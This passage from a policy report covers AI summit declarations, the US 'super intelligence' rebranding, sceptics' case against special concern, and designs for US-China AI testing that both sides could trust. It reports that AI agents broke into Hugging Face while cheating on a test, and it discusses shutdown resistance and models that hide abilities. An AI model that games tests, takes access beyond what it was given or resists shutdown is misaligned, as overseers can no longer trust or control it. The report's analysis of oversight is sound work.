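| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk |
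| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | China only | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | "potential security aspects" |

The Paris statement had 60 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but their priorities were access to AI, jobs, sustainability and narrowing the divide between rich and poor countries.

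The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the text, apparently for opposing reasons. The British government told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough to address harder questions about national security. The Americans declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

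Britain's refusal to sign can be interpreted in more than one way. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests it could show a willingness to defend what the Bletchley summit had started. But BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Birtwistle as saying it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. A trade body welcomed the decision partly because it would help British firms work with American partners, though Downing Street denied following Washington. Since governments may have refused either because the text did too little about danger or because it promised too much cooperation, we can't tell much from the number of signatures about how any of them estimates the risk.

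A year later, almost everyone signed the Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". In the only passage that touches on severe harm, the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise voluntary measures by industry.

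Negotiators had settled this passage before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, contains it word for word. India later delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of AI companies, told AFP that American support for the text showed it was "AI-industry approved".

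Her explanation fits what American officials were saying. Michael Kratsios, who led their delegation, said in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to eNCA (2026), and the United States endorsed the declaration the next day. The summit also helped both governments in ways unrelated to risk. Fortune (2026) reports that India used it to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

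Neither the Paris nor the Delhi declaration mentions the International AI Safety Report, although governments had commissioned it at the first summit and each full edition came out less than two weeks before the next summit opened. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to creating the UN panel, however. When the summits changed subject, governments lost the most natural occasion to respond to the Report together. That loss may have mattered more than any single word in the declarations.

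### A new meaning for "super intelligence"

In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's praise for the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates. Trump had told the UN that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November.

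In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order instead applies the term to everything federal law already counts as AI, though it also asks officials to work on a new definition.

Disagreement over what "super intelligence" means makes statements about risk harder to compare. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that a reader of a government report on the dangers of super intelligence might not know whether it meant ChatGPT or a machine that doesn't exist yet. In January 2026 the British government told the House of Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable. An American official using the new federal term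 for AI would have to say that many people already use it every day. These answers would look like a huge disagreement about AI, even though the officials might agree entirely about what the technology can do.

Even the US and China may not share the term "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to the term. But the Greek news site reporter.gr noted that Xi had not commented publicly on the new name and that his interpreters still used the Chinese for "artificial intelligence".

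### The case against special concern

Some critics dispute the premise that AI needs exceptional treatment. The best-known version of their argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but did so gradually and under human control. Their main claims are:

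- Better AI models change little until people build products with them and organisations adapt to those products. This takes decades, and longer where mistakes are dangerous.
- Ability is different from power. A capable system can do great harm only if it gains control over something important, and people seldom hand over such control before a system has proved reliable in less important work.
- Auditing, monitoring, limits on access and other familiar methods can keep AI under control even if nobody fully solves alignment.
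- Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero.
- Governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which would concentrate power.

The claim about speculative risk shows how people with the same risk estimate can want different policies. Suppose one official is sure that the probability of a catastrophe is 2 percent, while another sees a 90 percent chance that it is zero and a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent, which also averages 2 percent. For both, the earlier $1 billion measure that halves the probability of a $100 billion harm is worth exactly what it costs. But a study that established the true probability would be worth nothing to the first official and up to $900 million to the second, because she would then buy the measure only if the probability were 20 percent.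 This calculation ignores any harm that happens while she waits.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has a different reason for doubting the danger. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They argued that people evolved that desire and that machines would lack it unless someone built it in. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a design for future AI that plans its actions and has built-in drives that training can't change. If he is right that advanced AI will need a new design of this kind, evidence about today's language models may reveal little about it.

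Bengio replied to arguments like these in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argued that an AI system could resist being shut down without an evolved instinct, because staying switched on helps it reach almost any goal, and that governments shouldn't wait for certainty when so much is at stake. The Report's laboratory experiments with simulated oversight support the first point but don't show that a real loss of control would follow.

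Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on the Report, which probably helps explain why its findings on loss of control are so cautious. This caution makes the Report more credible to sceptics, but also lets them accept all of it without becoming more worried.

The incidents of 2026 count against LeCun and Zador's argument more than against Narayanan and Kapoor's. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, so they did damage without any desire to dominate. Language models also don't need to match people at everything to break into a network. Narayanan and Kapoor could blame the break-in on the ordinary security failures the UN panel found. But it fits less well with their expectation that people give AI power slowly, because the agents gained access nobody had given them.

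### Do new words change beliefs?

Experiments suggest that labels affect how the public sees AI, at least in the short run. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision-making systems to 397 people in one study and 622 in another, changing only the name. The name affected how complex the systems seemed and how much people trusted them. "Super intelligence" might have a similar effect, though the studies didn't test that term.

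Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested something closer to the dispute over which harms count. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Among the public, then, attention to one kind of harm doesn't seem to reduce attention to another, but it may at institutes, which have limited budgets and staff.

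Neither experiment studied officials as a group, and officials may react less. At the Harvard book talk, people who already knew the subject well were less likely than others to raise their risk estimates.

It is unclear whether neutral language kept the United States in the Network or pushed catastrophic risk off its agenda. The administration has declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report and called the UN panel an overreach, but it hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where the Network took its new name. NIST now credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. An agency that claims to have created a body is less likely to leave it. But the United States had also stayed for most of 2025, when the name still included "safety", so the new name may have made membership more comfortable without being necessary.

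Those who think something was lost in the change can point to how governments explained it. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justifies better measurement mainly on the grounds that it will create public trust, which the document calls vital to AI adoption. It doesn't mention any risk. CADE says the mandate changed as well as the name.

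However, the Network had little work on catastrophic risk to remove. Of the joint tests that members ran under the old name, only those on hacking covered anything close to a severe harm. The new name mostly describes what the Network was already doing. It could still matter later, because a member that wants joint tests for loss of control will now have to argue that they belong in a body for measurement. The Network's planned work on agents will give an early indication of the name's effect, since it could cover whether agents resist oversight or only whether they complete their tasks.

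## Can the United States and China test AI in ways both would trust?

The United States and China could already run the same test on an open-weight model and compare scores, even though they trust each other very little. They are much further from producing results that both would accept for the strongest closed models, because a country would have to give outsiders some access to its most valuable technology. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed in writing to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but apparently not to test anything together.

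### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The two governments had held the first session by the time Xi visited Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

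After the September visit, the two governments published separate accounts that largely match on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two items, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both governments said the next round of talks would take place by the end of November.

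The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. A warning from Washington would be fairly believable, since a government seldom gains by admitting that one of its country's models is out of control. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

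On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks, which the Treasury released. The remarks are an official statement of what the US government expects, and no matching Chinese statement appears to exist.

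Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese readout reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

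The phrase "minimum guardrails" in some headlines comes from an NBC interview with Trump and doesn't seem to appear in any official readout. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". The next day he told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

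| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry statement, September |
| Channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry statement, September |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, 10 November | None found |
| Guardrails | Trump's remarks, 19 and 20 November | None found |
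| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | None found |

Neither government appears to have announced an exchange of testing methods since the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Rivalry in the same week

Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports both remarks. The remarks are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two governments. His tone had softened since September, when he said of sharing AI with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S.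 relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi said during the same visit that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other".

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. Under their trade truce, Washington was supposed to hold off on new technology curbs in return for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Each side now has grounds to say the other doesn't keep its promises, which makes any agreement on testing harder to rely on.

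In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing chips separately to keep them from spoiling the talks on AI. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen did leave out chips. But Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely anyway, because Chinese officials could see a fight inside the US administration and didn't know whom to talk to.

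Bessent shows that one official can want both to cooperate with China and to beat it. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Ten days after his speech on exchanging test methods, he called Chinese models dangerous and said that any AI-based attack comes from them (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But American models carried out the summer's best-known break-ins, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. A Chinese official who heard Bessent's remarks would have more reason to expect that American test results about Chinese models will suit American policy.

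### Why methods are easier to share than results

A laboratory can check a test method for itself but has to take a test result on trust. Suppose CAISI gave a Chinese laboratory a method for catching models that deliberately score badly. The laboratory could train a model to hide an ability and see whether the method reveals it. If CAISI instead reported that a particular Chinese model was hiding abilities, the laboratory would have to wonder whether the report was honest.

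Sharing test methods also reveals less about a country's own models than sharing results does. China could learn what an unreleased American model can do and where its safeguards fail from a full set of test results, but not from the instructions for running the test.

The exchange could start with documents that are already public, such as the Network's guidance on automated tests, which China did not help write. Evaluation awareness would be a natural subject because testers in both countries face this problem.

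Sharing methods still carries some risk. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Good elicitation techniques improve any model's performance, so a rival could use them on its own. A detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons also shows which steps experts consider hardest. The two governments would probably start by sharing general techniques and keep the most sensitive questions to themselves.

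A shared method doesn't change anyone's risk estimate by itself, but it makes later results harder to dismiss.

### The same test, run separately

The easiest way to produce a result that both governments accept is for each to get it independently. An experiment on an open-weight model could work like this:

1. The two institutes choose a model and compare a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.
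2. They agree on the tasks, the settings, the marking rules and how far apart their scores can be before they investigate.
3. Each runs the test on its own computers and sends the other a fingerprint of its results, so that neither can adjust its score after seeing the other's.
4. They reveal their results at the same time.
5. If the scores are too far apart, they exchange transcripts and look for the cause.

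The limit in step 2 matters because honest testers can get different scores by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two testers' scores will differ by about 14 percentage points or more one time in 20. If each tester averages 16 attempts at every task, that gap falls to about 3.5 points. Without this calculation, the two governments could easily mistake a chance difference for cheating.

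This design removes the fear that a rival has invented its result. It reveals the test questions and some of each side's skill at elicitation, but no secrets about the model, which anyone can download. Starting with a French model could also avoid arguments about national pride.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes did much the same with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but without sealed results. CAISI has repeated some Chinese developers' tests on its own initiative. The American and Chinese governments appear never to have agreed on a test and then both run it.

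The main drawback is that the strongest American models are closed. On hacking, open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, so governments would get a joint finding well after the danger first appeared. The finding would still be useful, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and criminals in either country can use it. TAG24 reports that Bessent said in May that one aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments have reason to learn what such people could do with a model that is already public.

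### A host in a third country

A neutral country could test closed models without showing them to the rival. A developer would place its model on secure computers in that country, local testers would run an agreed test, and both governments would receive only the scores.

A host that both countries trusted reasonably well would reduce the suspicion that the tester is working for the other side. This would make a large difference, because readers give a report of danger much more weight when they are fairly sure the tester is honest.

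The danger is that someone could steal the whole model by copying its weights. The developer could keep the model at home and let the host send questions over the internet, but the developer would then see the questions and could secretly answer them with a safer model, which the host could not easily detect.

Singapore is the obvious candidate to host the tests. Its institute helped lead all three of the Network's joint testing exercises, and the country has good relations with both the United States and China. But Singapore belongs to the Network and China doesn't, so Beijing might want Chinese observers or a second host.

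The new chip rules require licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, CNA reports. A Singaporean host might therefore have to ask Washington for permission to buy more chips, or rent computers from an American company. Either would give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that the host was neutral. The US government could help by granting the host a standing licence for safety tests.

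No country appears to have hosted a test like this for the United States and China. Such a test would also be a big step for the US government, which in September wanted to test new models before even Britain saw them.

### Mixed teams

American and Chinese testers could instead work side by side and sign a single report. Each side would watch the test being set up and see the answers as they came in, so neither could fake a score or secretly choose settings that favored its own model.

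The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure an underground explosion at its own test site. They wanted to settle an argument about how well they could check the limit on the size of tests. They had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, after agreeing on stronger inspections. AI is harder in one respect, because someone who spends a week testing a model may learn how to get round its safeguards, while measuring an explosion reveals little about the bomb beyond its explosive power.

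Mixed teams expose more secrets than the other designs, because people remember what they see. They would also be politically awkward after November's allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, though China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. The closest precedent in AI is the joint testing of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI, which belong to allied governments.

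Requiring both sides to sign creates another problem, because either can block an embarrassing report. However, the absence of a report can itself be evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and a country's testers refuse to sign half of the reports that find danger in their own model. No report would then appear for 45 percent of dangerous models and 2.5 percent of safe ones. A missing report would be 18 times as likely for a dangerous model, so it should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 67 percent, just as a published finding of danger would.

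This works only if the teams seldom fail for other reasons. If a fifth of the tests failed because of disputes over tariffs or chips, the ratio would fall to about 2.5 and the estimate would rise only to 22 percent. A government with something to hide could blame a trade dispute for the failure. The two sides would do better to agree in advance that each may publish its own account if they can't write one together.

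### Records that the other side can check

Testers can also announce which tests they plan to run, which makes it harder to publish only the convenient results. They can then save the settings, the software, every instruction and every answer, so that a suspicious reader can check whether the set-up was fair.

The other side could check a random sample of the transcripts instead of all of them. If a tester had invented 20 of its 200 transcripts, a reader who picked 20 at random and could tell false ones from real ones would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one fake. For an open-weight model, the reader can rerun the chosen tasks, but one mismatch proves little because a model may answer differently each time. For a closed model, someone would have to watch the tester rerun the tasks, which would again require a host or a mixed team.

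Records have already settled one disagreement between friendly countries, over Singapore's maths score in the 2024 joint exercise. Records might also explain why CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two different scores on the same exploit benchmark.

The records from the most important tests are the hardest to share. A transcript of a successful cyberattack is partly instructions for carrying one out, and a transcript about a virus could be more dangerous. Testers could black out the dangerous parts, but a reader who already distrusts them will wonder what else they removed. For these subjects, the two countries could first check each other's records on harmless substitute tasks, which would at least show whether the tester's methods were sound.

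### What scientists have agreed without their governments

Scientists from China and Western countries have been meeting unofficially to discuss these problems since 2023. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

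- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks
- deceiving its makers or regulators

In Venice that September, they called for ways to check developers' test results while protecting secrets, and said states might eventually use these methods to check one another's claims.

The Singapore Consensus grew out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from Chinese institutions and leading American developers. It sets out priorities for safety research and identifies some evaluations and verification methods as areas where rivals can cooperate without giving up much competitive advantage. This supports the case for starting with methods.

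These meetings show that experts from different countries can agree on what to test for. They are weaker evidence about how much Chinese and American scientists agree in general, because people who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to attend. The agreements also leave out the hardest part, which is choosing a test for each red line and a score that counts as crossing it. Without these, two governments can both oppose AI that "seeks power" and still disagree about whether a particular model has done so.

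The usual objection is that scientists can't bind officials. Scientists have no authority to hand over a closed model, license chips or admit a foreign inspector, and one who signs a statement in Venice may have no influence at home. The chip rules, which came out more than a year and a half after the Singapore conference, made Singapore less useful as a neutral host, and nothing in the Consensus could have prevented that.

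The nuclear case is somewhat encouraging. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed earthquake sensors near a Soviet test site, two years before the governments ran their official experiment. The scientists showed that monitoring on Soviet soil was possible, but they succeeded partly because Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to limit nuclear testing.

American and Chinese universities could do the same for AI by running one agreed test on an open-weight model and publishing everything. Neither government would have to approve a joint programme. If the scores matched, the exchange Bessent promised could start from a worked example. Officials in both countries could still ignore it, but would find it harder to claim that the two sides can't test AI together.
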